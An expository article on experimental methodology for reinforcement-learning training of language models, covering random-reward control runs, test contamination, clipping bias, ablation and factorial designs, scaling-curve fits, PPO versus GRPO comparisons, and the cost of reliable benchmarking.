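Re-testing the chosen checkpoint with new seeds removes the score inflation from sampling, but not the inflation from choosing it on the same problems. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another removes both.

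Picking the best checkpoint biases a comparison less when both methods do it. If each method's score is the best of ten equally noisy checkpoints, the inflation cancels on average. It doesn't cancel when one method has more checkpoints to choose from. For example, if each checkpoint is evaluated once, a method with ten checkpoints gains 3.5 points over a method with three. Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with an old method's final checkpoint gives the new method the full 7.7 points.

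## Random rewards as a control

Training can raise a model's score in ways that have little to do with what the reward measures. The model may settle on one answer format, stop repeating itself, or rely more on a method it already uses. Researchers can measure such effects by training one copy of the starting model with correct rewards and another with random ones, keeping all other settings the same. If the second copy improves, the improvement can't come from information about which answers are right, because random rewards contain none.

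### Large gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same collection of questions under several kinds of reward. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 49.4% by these amounts:

| What training rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
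| That most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss raised the score by 21.4 points and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1, a difference of 7.7 points. This difference doesn't depend on the 49.4% starting score, which Chandak and colleagues consider too low.

Only the random reward is a strict control, because it does not depend on the response. Rewarding the model's most common answer often rewards a correct one, and even rewarding a wrong label can give the model useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, and that a response must contain a readable answer to match one. Rewarding any boxed answer teaches the model the expected format.

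Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the reward probability was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, a batch of 1,024 answers contains about one reward on average, and over a third of batches contain none. With a probability of zero, all advantages were zero and the model did not improve.

On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' release, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

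Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models gained significantly only from correct rewards, and random rewards either did not improve the Llama models or made them worse. Only Qwen's mathematics models therefore showed large gains from random rewards, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version improved more slowly than the larger one.

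### How clipping could create a signal

Random rewards should leave a policy where it is on average. A coin toss doesn't depend on the answer, so the expected advantage of every answer is zero, and so is the expected gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho]=0.$$

Shao and colleagues argued that PPO-style clipping upsets this balance. The clip blocks a token's gradient once its ratio $\rho$ has moved too far in the direction that the advantage favours. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, this gives three cases:

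| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | up | blocked | up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | up | down | none |
| Above 1.2 | blocked | down | down |

When rewards are random, clipping on average pulls a token's probability back towards its old value if earlier updates on the same batch have moved it out of range. This pull appears to be one-sided for likely tokens, because their upper limit is above 100%. A token with an old probability of 85%, for example, can only be pulled up. Shao and colleagues concluded that the policy gradually concentrates on what it already does most often.

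Considering one token at a time probably exaggerates this bias. Suppose the only alternative to the 85% token is a token at 15%, which has a clipping range of 12% to 18%. If noise lifts the likely token above 88%, the unlikely one falls below 12%, and the clip raises it again, which lowers the likely one. If noise lowers the likely token below 82%, the unlikely one rises above 18%, and the clip reverses that too. These limits are equally far from 85%, but the likely token's log-odds can rise by 0.26 and fall by only 0.22 before the clip takes effect. A small bias towards the likely token remains, and it could add up over many updates.

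A bias towards familiar behaviour raises accuracy only if that behaviour works well. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 28.0% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

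The experimenters also induced the habit without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. But code is not the whole explanation, because the MATH-500 gain was as large as before when they rewarded answers for matching wrong labels only if the answers contained no Python. Discouraging repetition also improved the model, so training on random rewards may strengthen several useful habits.

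### Runs without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the clipping account by disabling the clip. They either removed it from the loss or used each batch of rollouts for only one update, by enlarging the minibatch or shrinking the rollout batch. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points and increased the use of code when clipping was active, but did not reliably improve accuracy when it was disabled.

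Both kinds of test are inconclusive. The runs with altered batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, so they may have stayed flat because they trained less. The runs with the clip removed from the loss kept the number of updates, but their results varied greatly between seeds, and some reached high accuracy. The original paper therefore presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision makes a stronger claim, giving clipping bias as the explanation.

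Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They trained the same model with largely the same settings and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping made the policy more predictable, but entropy rose in the unclipped runs, so improvement didn't depend on the policy becoming more concentrated.

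They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction. This is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A bias 17 times smaller but constant in direction would grow in proportion to the number of updates and equal the noise after about 300.

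Chen and colleagues propose instead that accurate models have less to lose from random rewards. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, correct rewards minus their group mean give those answers a total advantage of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G},$$

while random rewards give them zero on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance of this loss also falls, from 1 to 0.44, which could explain why stronger models fluctuate less under random rewards. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the average push towards correct answers is still zero.

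Their most striking run used a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before exploding gradients made the run fail. Llama models can therefore respond to random rewards, but the starting score of 65.6% is suspiciously low, because DeepSeek's much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 84.9% in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Answers in this run were limited to 8,192 tokens, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish within that limit.

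Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some evidence that the algorithm itself is biased. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO favoured options that were already likely, whereas plain REINFORCE did not. When language models were trained with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and another algorithm, REBEL, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. Clipping may contribute to the gains, but the runs without clipping conflict, which makes it hard to accept as the main cause.

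### Tests the model has already seen

Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that Qwen2.5 saw many of the test problems during pre-training and random rewards help it retrieve the answers. To check for such contamination, they gave models only the first 60% of each problem and asked for a continuation. The table shows how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
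|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 release | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's continuations also contained the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama's. These results are very hard to explain without memorisation, since the missing text often includes the numbers or the question itself. The contrast between the two AIME years also matches the pattern of gains in *Spurious Rewards*.

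Memorising a problem doesn't prove that random rewards work by retrieving its answer, so Wu and colleagues also trained models on new problems. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps of calculation, and separately on 700 with ten, keeping 300 of each for validation. Because an exact match with a long decimal is rare, they gave partial credit for an answer $a$ close to the true value $b$:

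$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right).$$

If the true value is 6490.42, an answer of 6490 earns a reward of 0.79 and 6480 earns about 0.50. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed performance.

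These results show that mathematical ability alone doesn't guarantee a gain from random rewards. They don't isolate the effect of contamination, because the type of problem and the form of the correct reward also changed. A habit that helps with competition problems may do little for long decimal arithmetic. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would make a better control. Wu and colleagues also note that Qwen's gains mostly bring it up to the score it already had without a chat template, so part of the effect may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

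The contamination and clipping accounts can both be partly right. Wu and colleagues suggest that memorised answers consist of very likely tokens, which clipping would favour. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memory retrieval inside the network and links it to particular layers. However, its tests treat a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes much of what they are meant to establish. A model's answer can also become correct because the model has started using the expected format.

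### One model at different stages of training

A 2026 study, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoids leaked answers by using newly generated word problems. It also makes it possible to compare versions of one model, because the developers of OLMo-2-7B released checkpoints from throughout its training. The experimenters trained these checkpoints for 500 steps, usually with four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones. Three of them show the main pattern:

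| Checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training, 34 billion tokens | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training, 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion more tokens of mid-training | – | 26.8 |

Mid-training is a later stage of training that uses more curated, task-focused text. Random rewards became effective soon after it began, although the architecture and parameter count stayed the same. The problems were new, so memorised answers can't fully explain the 26.8-point gain.

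The pattern is much less regular than the description of three stages of development suggests. At the third checkpoint, four of the eight random-reward runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these four produced most of the average gain. Across all twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Many of the study's charts show mainly the best seed, which makes the later stage look more consistent. Choosing a seed by its test score also uses the correct answers, which the random-reward procedure was designed to exclude.

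The experimenters then trained the last two checkpoints in the table on identical saved answers with identical random rewards, using 16 runs for each combination. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints received the same random rewards for the same correct and wrong answers.

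The corresponding result with answers from the earlier checkpoint depends on a single run. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one, but one of the later checkpoint's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average.

Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. When the instruction was random too, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Some runs can therefore improve without real questions if the prompt brings out the relevant behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the model may only be learning to answer more consistently.

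### Why one model family is not enough

The same training pressure can help one model and harm another. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its MATH-500 answers, but was right in only 21% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. An algorithm that strengthens existing habits would raise Qwen2.5-Math's score and lower this model's, though neither model would learn any mathematics from the reward. *Mirage or Method?* makes the related argument that such unusual results depend on how well the pretrained model already suits the task, as measured by pass@k.

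Published methods have the same problem. Shao and colleagues tested one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and another that trains on a single question. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Shao's team did not retune the methods extensively and used the same single question for every model. Their one-question run also brought Qwen2.5-7B to only 54.8%, while the original developers' checkpoint scored 71.2% in the same evaluation.

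A result on Qwen alone doesn't show whether the gain came from the method, Qwen's existing behavior or test problems it had already seen. Adding a second Qwen model may not help, since it probably shares much of the same pre-training data. A general claim needs both a model from another family, to check whether the gain is specific to Qwen, and a test written after the models' release, to rule out familiar problems. Results can also vary within a family, as 5 billion more training tokens considerably changed the OLMo checkpoints' response.

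### What a placebo run can show about an algorithm

A random-reward run can show that a model would have improved without information about correct answers. To compare two algorithms, researchers need such a run for each, because algorithms respond differently to random rewards. Suppose a new algorithm scores 78% and GRPO 75% with correct rewards, and 70% and 66% with random ones. The new algorithm leads in both conditions, so its 3-point lead with correct rewards is not evidence that it learns more from them. If it had scored 60% with random rewards, it would be more plausible that it learns more from correct ones, although a stabilisation trick or better tuning could still explain the lead.

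Subtracting the random-reward result from the correct-reward result can overstate the benefit of training when random rewards do damage. If correct rewards add 7 points and random ones remove 6, the difference is 13 points, but the model trained with correct rewards has improved by only 7. A large gain from random rewards also doesn't prove that the gain from correct rewards is equally superficial, because similar scores can have different causes. After 150 steps in *Spurious Rewards*, 82% of answers contained code under random rewards, compared with 47% under correct ones, which had also improved the model's reasoning in ordinary language.

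Even if random rewards don't improve a model's score, a gain from rewarding correct answers doesn't prove that the model learned to reason. Rewards for correct answers usually require a final answer that the grader can read, so they can teach the format even when random rewards do not. A run that rewards only the format tests for this. Random-reward runs also need several seeds, because random rewards can greatly improve some runs and not others.

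Another control is to vary the training problems while keeping the reward rule the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used DAPO to train models on generated logic puzzles with invented words. Training on the richest logic, which included "and", "or", "not" and "for all", raised average accuracy on eight outside benchmarks by up to 10.66 points over the base model. That gain includes any improvement the same training would have produced with random rewards. But puzzles with simpler logic led to smaller gains that levelled off early. A general effect of running DAPO would probably have appeared with both kinds of puzzle, so the difference suggests the content of the training problems mattered.

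## Experimental designs that isolate the method

To find out which part of a new recipe raised the score, researchers have to train the model with some parts and without others, because training with random rewards can't show this. Their conclusions depend heavily on which combinations they choose.

### Adding and removing two tricks

Suppose a plain algorithm scores 50%. With trick A it scores 58%, with trick B 56%, and with both 60%. The tricks overlap, as they might if both prevented the same kind of collapse, so together they add 10 points instead of 14. These four scores give quite different credit to each trick, depending on how an experimenter compares them:

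| Comparison | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A, then B | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Add B, then A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Add each separately to the plain algorithm | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Remove each separately from the full recipe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Average over all four combinations | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Every row is correct, but the rows apply to different decisions. The third row is for someone who uses the plain algorithm and wants to add one trick. The fourth is for someone who uses the full recipe and wants to drop one trick. Dropping both would lose 10 points, not 6. If the tricks worked only in combination, the pattern would reverse, and each would look useless when added alone and essential when removed.

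Now suppose A is a paper's new idea and B is a trick borrowed from earlier work. The full recipe beats the plain algorithm by 10 points, but its lead falls to 60 − 56 = 4 points if the comparison method also uses B. This second comparison takes only one extra configuration, and it measures how much A adds for people who already use B. Measuring A's 8-point gain without B as well requires testing all four combinations, as Engstrom and colleagues did for PPO and TRPO.

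### Full and fractional factorials

A full factorial design trains every combination, so five tricks require 32 recipes, compared with six for adding or removing them one at a time. But every factorial run helps to measure every trick. With one run per recipe, each trick's average effect is estimated by comparing the 16 runs that use it with the 16 that don't. Removing one trick at a time would need 16 runs of each of six recipes, or 96 in total, to reach the same precision. The main drawback of the factorial is that the average includes combinations nobody would use, and a few combinations that collapse during training can dominate the average.

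A fractional factorial trains only a selected part of the combinations. Add a third trick, C, that has no effect at all, and suppose an experimenter trains four of the eight combinations: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three. The scores are 58, 56, 50 and 60. The apparent effect of C is the average with it minus the average without it:

$$\frac{50+60}{2}-\frac{58+56}{2}=-2.$$

The 2-point drop that seems to come from C is half of the 4-point overlap between A and B. Larger fractions avoid this problem. For five tricks, 16 suitably chosen recipes separate the effect of each trick from the overlap of each pair, as long as interactions among three or more tricks are negligible.

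| Design | What it measures | Recipes for five tricks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one by one | Effect of each trick, given the earlier ones | 6 | Credit depends on the order |
| Removing one at a time | Loss when the full recipe lacks one trick | 6 | Overlapping tricks look unimportant |
| Full factorial | Average effects and all interactions | 32 | Cost, and combinations that collapse |
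| Half of the factorial | Average effects and pairwise interactions | 16 | Larger interactions have to be small |
| Same tricks for both methods | Effect of the new idea, given the tricks | 2 | Does not separate the tricks |
| Equal tuning for both methods | Difference when both are near their best | 2, each at several settings | Depends on the settings searched |

### Higher ceilings and faster progress

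All these designs can compare scores after a fixed amount of training, but the ranking may change later. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore compared whole learning curves. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 steps they measured its accuracy on 1,000 maths problems held back from the training set, and they fitted the results with

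$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. The model has made half of its total gain when $C=C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the algorithm can raise the ceiling $A$, or it can help the model approach the same ceiling with less compute.

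The distinction matters when a method with a higher ceiling improves slowly at first. Suppose both methods start at 30% with $B=1$. Method X has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of its total gain at 2,000 GPU-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 65% and reaches half of its gain at 5,000. After 4,000 GPU-hours, X leads by 50.0% to 45.6%. The curves cross at 16,000, and by 50,000 Y leads by 61.8% to 58.8%. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern with larger batches and longer answer limits, which slowed early progress but led to higher accuracy in the end.

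They tested individual changes in two ways. They first added changes to a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Two of the choices came out very differently:

| Change | Added to the baseline | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
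| CISPO loss in place of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, but $B$ falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |

The benefits of 32-bit arithmetic and CISPO seem to overlap. The more precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch between the generation and training software, while CISPO, a plain policy gradient with truncated importance weights, limits the damage from that mismatch. Each would therefore make the other less necessary. Khatri and colleagues keep both, partly because removing the 32-bit arithmetic did hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model.

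The short runs may also have given poor estimates of the ceiling. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 4,000-hour run supplies only about 17 measurements, and the baseline became unstable after roughly 3,500 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most research budgets allow. In its experiments, a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, fitted the training data about as well as the sigmoid, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99 for both. When a curve without a ceiling fits about as well as one with a ceiling, the data can't determine where the ceiling is.

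Khatri and colleagues estimated the noise in their fits by training ScaleRL three times. The ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, which they rounded up to a margin of 0.02. That margin is too narrow for comparing two single runs. If the three ceilings spanned 0.03, their standard deviation would be about 0.018, and a gap between two runs would have to exceed 0.05 to be significant. The 0.09 gain from 32-bit arithmetic exceeds this threshold, but only if fits to short, less stable runs are equally precise, which is doubtful. The difference in $B$ has no error margin. To compare $B$ between recipes, the researchers also set all the curves to the same average ceiling, so any small difference in ceiling became an apparent difference in speed.

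ScaleRL combines eight choices, so running the full recipe once and then once without each choice takes nine runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, or 144,000 in total. A full factorial design would test all 256 combinations and take 4.1 million GPU-hours. A fractional factorial design with 16 runs would take 256,000, and it would compare eight runs with eight for each choice without confounding individual effects with pairwise interactions. But many of those runs would probably become unstable long before 16,000 GPU-hours, so the design would suit shorter runs better.

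### Whether the small runs predicted the large one

In the paper's main result, a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely followed a curve predicted from its own first 50,000 hours, not from the small experiments. For the larger mixture-of-experts model, the paper similarly predicts accuracy up to 45,000 hours from the first 16,000.

The small runs helped to choose a recipe that stayed stable at a much larger scale. They also supported the forecasting method, since curves fitted to the first 8,000 hours predicted the next 8,000 well. They did not predict the large run's final accuracy. ScaleRL had a ceiling of 0.61 in the smaller setting, while the large run, which used a bigger batch, approached 0.645.

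The forecast also depended on the type of curve. A power law fitted to the same large run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, while the sigmoid gave 0.645. Khatri and colleagues use this contrast to justify the sigmoid, so the run isn't a fully independent test of it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Someone with a stable run of 4,000 GPU-hours can therefore make a reasonable forecast for 8,000, but has little basis for one at 100,000.

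### PPO and GRPO with the same policy loss

Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of how PPO and GRPO calculate advantages, and found that the ranking of the two algorithms depends on batch size. PPO and GRPO implementations usually differ in several other ways, but here both used the same policy loss, including IcePop's masking of tokens with extreme ratios, and the same starting model, optimiser, policy learning rate and number of rollouts per update.

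Some differences between GRPO and PPO were hard to remove. GRPO sampled up to 16 answers per question while PPO sampled one, and the two methods normalised advantages differently. In the maths experiments, PPO's critic also received reference solutions. When Wei and colleagues trained critics without them, average test accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, so the solutions are unlikely to explain PPO's lead at small batches.

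They also varied how much PPO relied on its critic. PPO can base an early token's advantage largely on the critic's prediction a little later in the answer, instead of waiting for the final reward. This practice, called bootstrapping, reduces noise but introduces bias when the critic is wrong. A parameter $\alpha$ controls it, with smaller values meaning more bootstrapping. These are average accuracies on five maths benchmarks, with three training seeds:

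| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 |

Heavily bootstrapped PPO leads GRPO at small batches and loses to it at 1,024 and above, while PPO with less bootstrapping ends level with GRPO. Wei and colleagues explain this by looking at the direction of the gradient. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, and let $\nu$ measure the method's noise. A batch of $N$ rollouts then has an expected cosine of about

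$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}}.$$

If GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, and PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=200$, a batch of 100 rollouts gives GRPO a cosine of 0.30 and PPO 0.46. With 10,000 rollouts, GRPO reaches 0.95 and PPO only 0.79, because averaging removes noise but not bias. The formula closely matched measured gradients on two simulated control tasks. Wei and colleagues did not check it in the same detail on language models, where the optimiser and slightly stale rollouts weaken the link between gradient direction and progress.

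The study counts one method as ahead when its average exceeds the other's by more than two standard errors of the difference. Fixing such a rule in advance is useful, but this threshold is lenient for so few runs. With three seeds per method, a t-test with that threshold would declare a lead about 12% of the time when the methods were equally good. Over dozens of comparisons, some of the reported leads are probably due to chance. The reversal in mathematics is much less likely to be, since PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ leads by about three standard errors at 16 rollouts and trails by about nine at 1,024.

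The results for computer-terminal agents are weaker because each method was trained with only one seed. PPO's best leads were 4.7 points at 128 rollouts and 5.9 at 512. With one run per method, these leads are significant only if the spread between training seeds is below 1.7 and 2.1 points, and nobody measured that spread. Compute was not a decisive obstacle to running more seeds at the smallest batch size. By the paper's estimates, one PPO run at that size took 91 GPU-hours, so two more seeds for each of the three methods would have taken roughly 540. Even twice that would have been small compared with the 21,000 GPU-hours used in all the language-model experiments.

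### Batch size, learning rate and total training

Wei and colleagues gave every maths run 800 updates, regardless of batch size. A run with four rollouts per update therefore learned from 3,200 answers, and a run with 4,096 learned from 3.3 million. The comparison within each row of the table is still fair to both methods, but the reason the ranking changes between rows is less certain, because larger batches also meant far more training data. Perhaps PPO learns faster at first and GRPO catches up given enough data, whatever the batch size. The gradient measurements on the control tasks favour the batch-size explanation, but comparing runs trained on equal numbers of answers would test it directly on language models.

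The policy's learning rate was also the same throughout. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, showed in August 2026 why that matters. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, using eight answers per question, and recorded how long it took to reach 77% on AIME 2024 and 2025. Most runs scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size:

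| Questions per update | Learning rate, in millionths | Answers needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.0 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.0 (unchanged) | 205,000 | 16.9 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 1,024 | 2.8 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 4,096 | 5.7 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Doubling the batch with the old learning rate required 67% more answers, and someone who ran only that comparison could have concluded that a batch of 256 was worse. With the higher learning rate, the larger batch needed about the same number of answers and took 20% less time. These figures are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the models only at intervals. For example, the third run was at 76.7% when they counted it as reaching the target, and it might have needed up to a third more answers.

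With the square-root rule, runs with 64 to 1,024 questions per update followed similar curves when plotted against the number of answers, but runs with 2,048 and 4,096 fell behind. The rule is only a starting point for tuning, but it suggests how far from ideal a fixed learning rate could be in Wei and colleagues' experiments, since it would call for a learning rate 32 times higher for their largest batch than for their smallest. A similar problem might explain part of the slow start that Khatri and colleagues observed with large batches, if they kept the same learning rate for all of them.

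Comparisons can be unfair when papers define "batch size" differently. Li and colleagues found that 128 questions with eight answers each behaved much like 64 questions with 16 answers each, so the total number of answers was the relevant quantity. If one paper counts questions and another counts answers, two batches reported as 128 may differ in size by a factor of eight or more.

### Equal tuning budgets

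The learning rate is one of many settings that can favour a method. Jordan, White and colleagues cite 2023 work by Theresa Eimer and others among the evidence that evaluation results are sensitive to such choices. Eimer's later talk, *Is My RL Algorithm a Good Tool?*, lists "set hyperparameters" as a single step of current practice, before the repeated runs. A paper can easily report those runs in detail and leave out how many settings its authors tried first.

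Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and the score of each varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 settings is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Trying 20 settings for the new algorithm and one for the old therefore gives the new one an average lead of 5.6 points. Repeating the runs with new seeds would remove a lead caused by a lucky seed, but not this one, because the tuned model really is better. This lead disappears only when the old algorithm is tuned in the same way.

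No definition of equal tuning is perfect. Twenty trials may cover the useful range of a method with one important hyperparameter but barely explore a method with four. Wei and colleagues tried two critic learning rates and two numbers of critic passes per batch, settings that GRPO doesn't have, and compared three PPO variants with one version of GRPO. Picking the best of three noisy averages helps PPO a little, though all three variants scored above GRPO at the two smallest batch sizes in maths. A sensible solution is to give each method the same total compute for its search and report the best score found after each number of trials. Readers can then see whether a method is better throughout the search or only after many trials.

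The best of several settings scores well partly by luck, as does the best of several checkpoints, so the final comparison needs new seeds and new test problems. Jordan, White and colleagues go further and treat the procedure for choosing settings as part of the algorithm. They consider an algorithm fully specified only when the user has nothing left to tune.

### Whether reliable benchmarking is affordable

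Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that equal tuning, many tasks and enough seeds are together too expensive for most researchers. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic reinforcement-learning tasks to learn the true distribution of scores. They then drew small samples from these results and checked how often the usual bootstrap intervals were wrong. They concluded that, when all tasks count equally, the intervals are trustworthy only with about 100 seeds per algorithm and task, although one of their figures shows a threshold of 50. Many influential papers used one to five seeds. Even with 100 seeds, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1.

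The number 100 doesn't transfer directly to a comparison of two training methods for language models. Jordan and colleagues wanted intervals for eight algorithms to hold simultaneously, and they applied a strict correction based on all 112 pairs of algorithm and task. A paper that names one comparison and one average score in advance needs no such correction. With a spread as small as the one Fu and colleagues measured, about three seeds can be enough to detect a 2-point gain. But a claim that one algorithm is best in general is much closer to the problem Jordan and colleagues studied.

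They also object that a benchmark can show that an algorithm worked but not why. In their survey of reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% of the empirical papers measured performance, while about 35% contained what they call scientific testing, or controlled experiments to understand how an algorithm works. Such experiments can be designed for almost any budget. Qi and colleagues provided a good example with language models when they changed the number format, because this tested a specific reason for the differences between algorithms instead of adding another ranking.

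Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, agrees that evaluation is the main problem but proposes more benchmarking. Vinitsky argues that researchers still use variants of PPO after ten years because the field has no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results. In Vinitsky's view, nobody cares about Atari or GSM8K for its own sake, so anyone who publishes a new algorithm implicitly claims that its gain will carry over to other problems. Readers have little evidence for that and stay with PPO, which has already worked in games, robotics and language models. New techniques such as GRPO enter common use when they accompany a breakthrough, even if they would do worse on the next problem.

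Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of tasks and keeping the changes that improve on the previous best under an agreed rule. This requires a lot of compute, so the essay recommends faster simulation. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes 12 environments that each run at a million steps per second, and PufferLib's developers report that version 3.0 trains at up to 4 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, a run of 100 million steps takes 25 seconds, and 100 seeds take about 42 minutes. For simple tasks, this largely answers the objection that running 100 seeds takes too much compute. Vinitsky acknowledges that these tasks are still substitutes for the problems people care about, and that fast simulators favour algorithms limited by the supply of experience.

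Fast simulators help much less with language models, because running the model takes most of the compute. Wei and colleagues estimate that generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time for terminal agents. Their language-model runs averaged about 220 GPU-hours each, including tuning and evaluation, so 100 seeds for each of two methods would take about 44,000 GPU-hours. Shorter or smaller runs save money but may miss the effects that matter. In an interview summarised by the newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Ross Taylor argued that most open research on reasoning since DeepSeek-R1 had been unhelpful because it lacked the compute to reveal what matters. The learning curves in *JustRL* support that concern, as they separated only after 2,000 steps.

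More benchmarks also help only if they can expose a failure to generalise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compare models trained on a benchmark's training problems with models trained on its test problems. If the two score about the same, the benchmark gives little information about how well a model generalises. Reinforcement-learning methods with strong benchmark scores did poorly when the difficulty, the type of problem or the facts a problem assumes changed. This supports Vinitsky's diagnosis but weakens the case for adding more standard tests. A few tests that differ substantially from the training problems may be more informative than many that resemble them.

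Most groups probably cannot establish a general ranking of algorithms for language models, but they can test whether one change improves one kind of model under stated conditions, and whether the proposed explanation for the improvement is right.

### A minimum protocol for a small budget

A researcher who can afford about 16 runs of a small model can compare one new idea with one existing method:

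- Give both methods the same starting model, software, tricks and number of sampled answers, so that only the new idea differs.
- Try the same three learning rates for each method, with one run per rate. Choose the best on problems that are not in the final tests. This takes six runs.
- Train five new seeds per method at the chosen rates and report all ten results.
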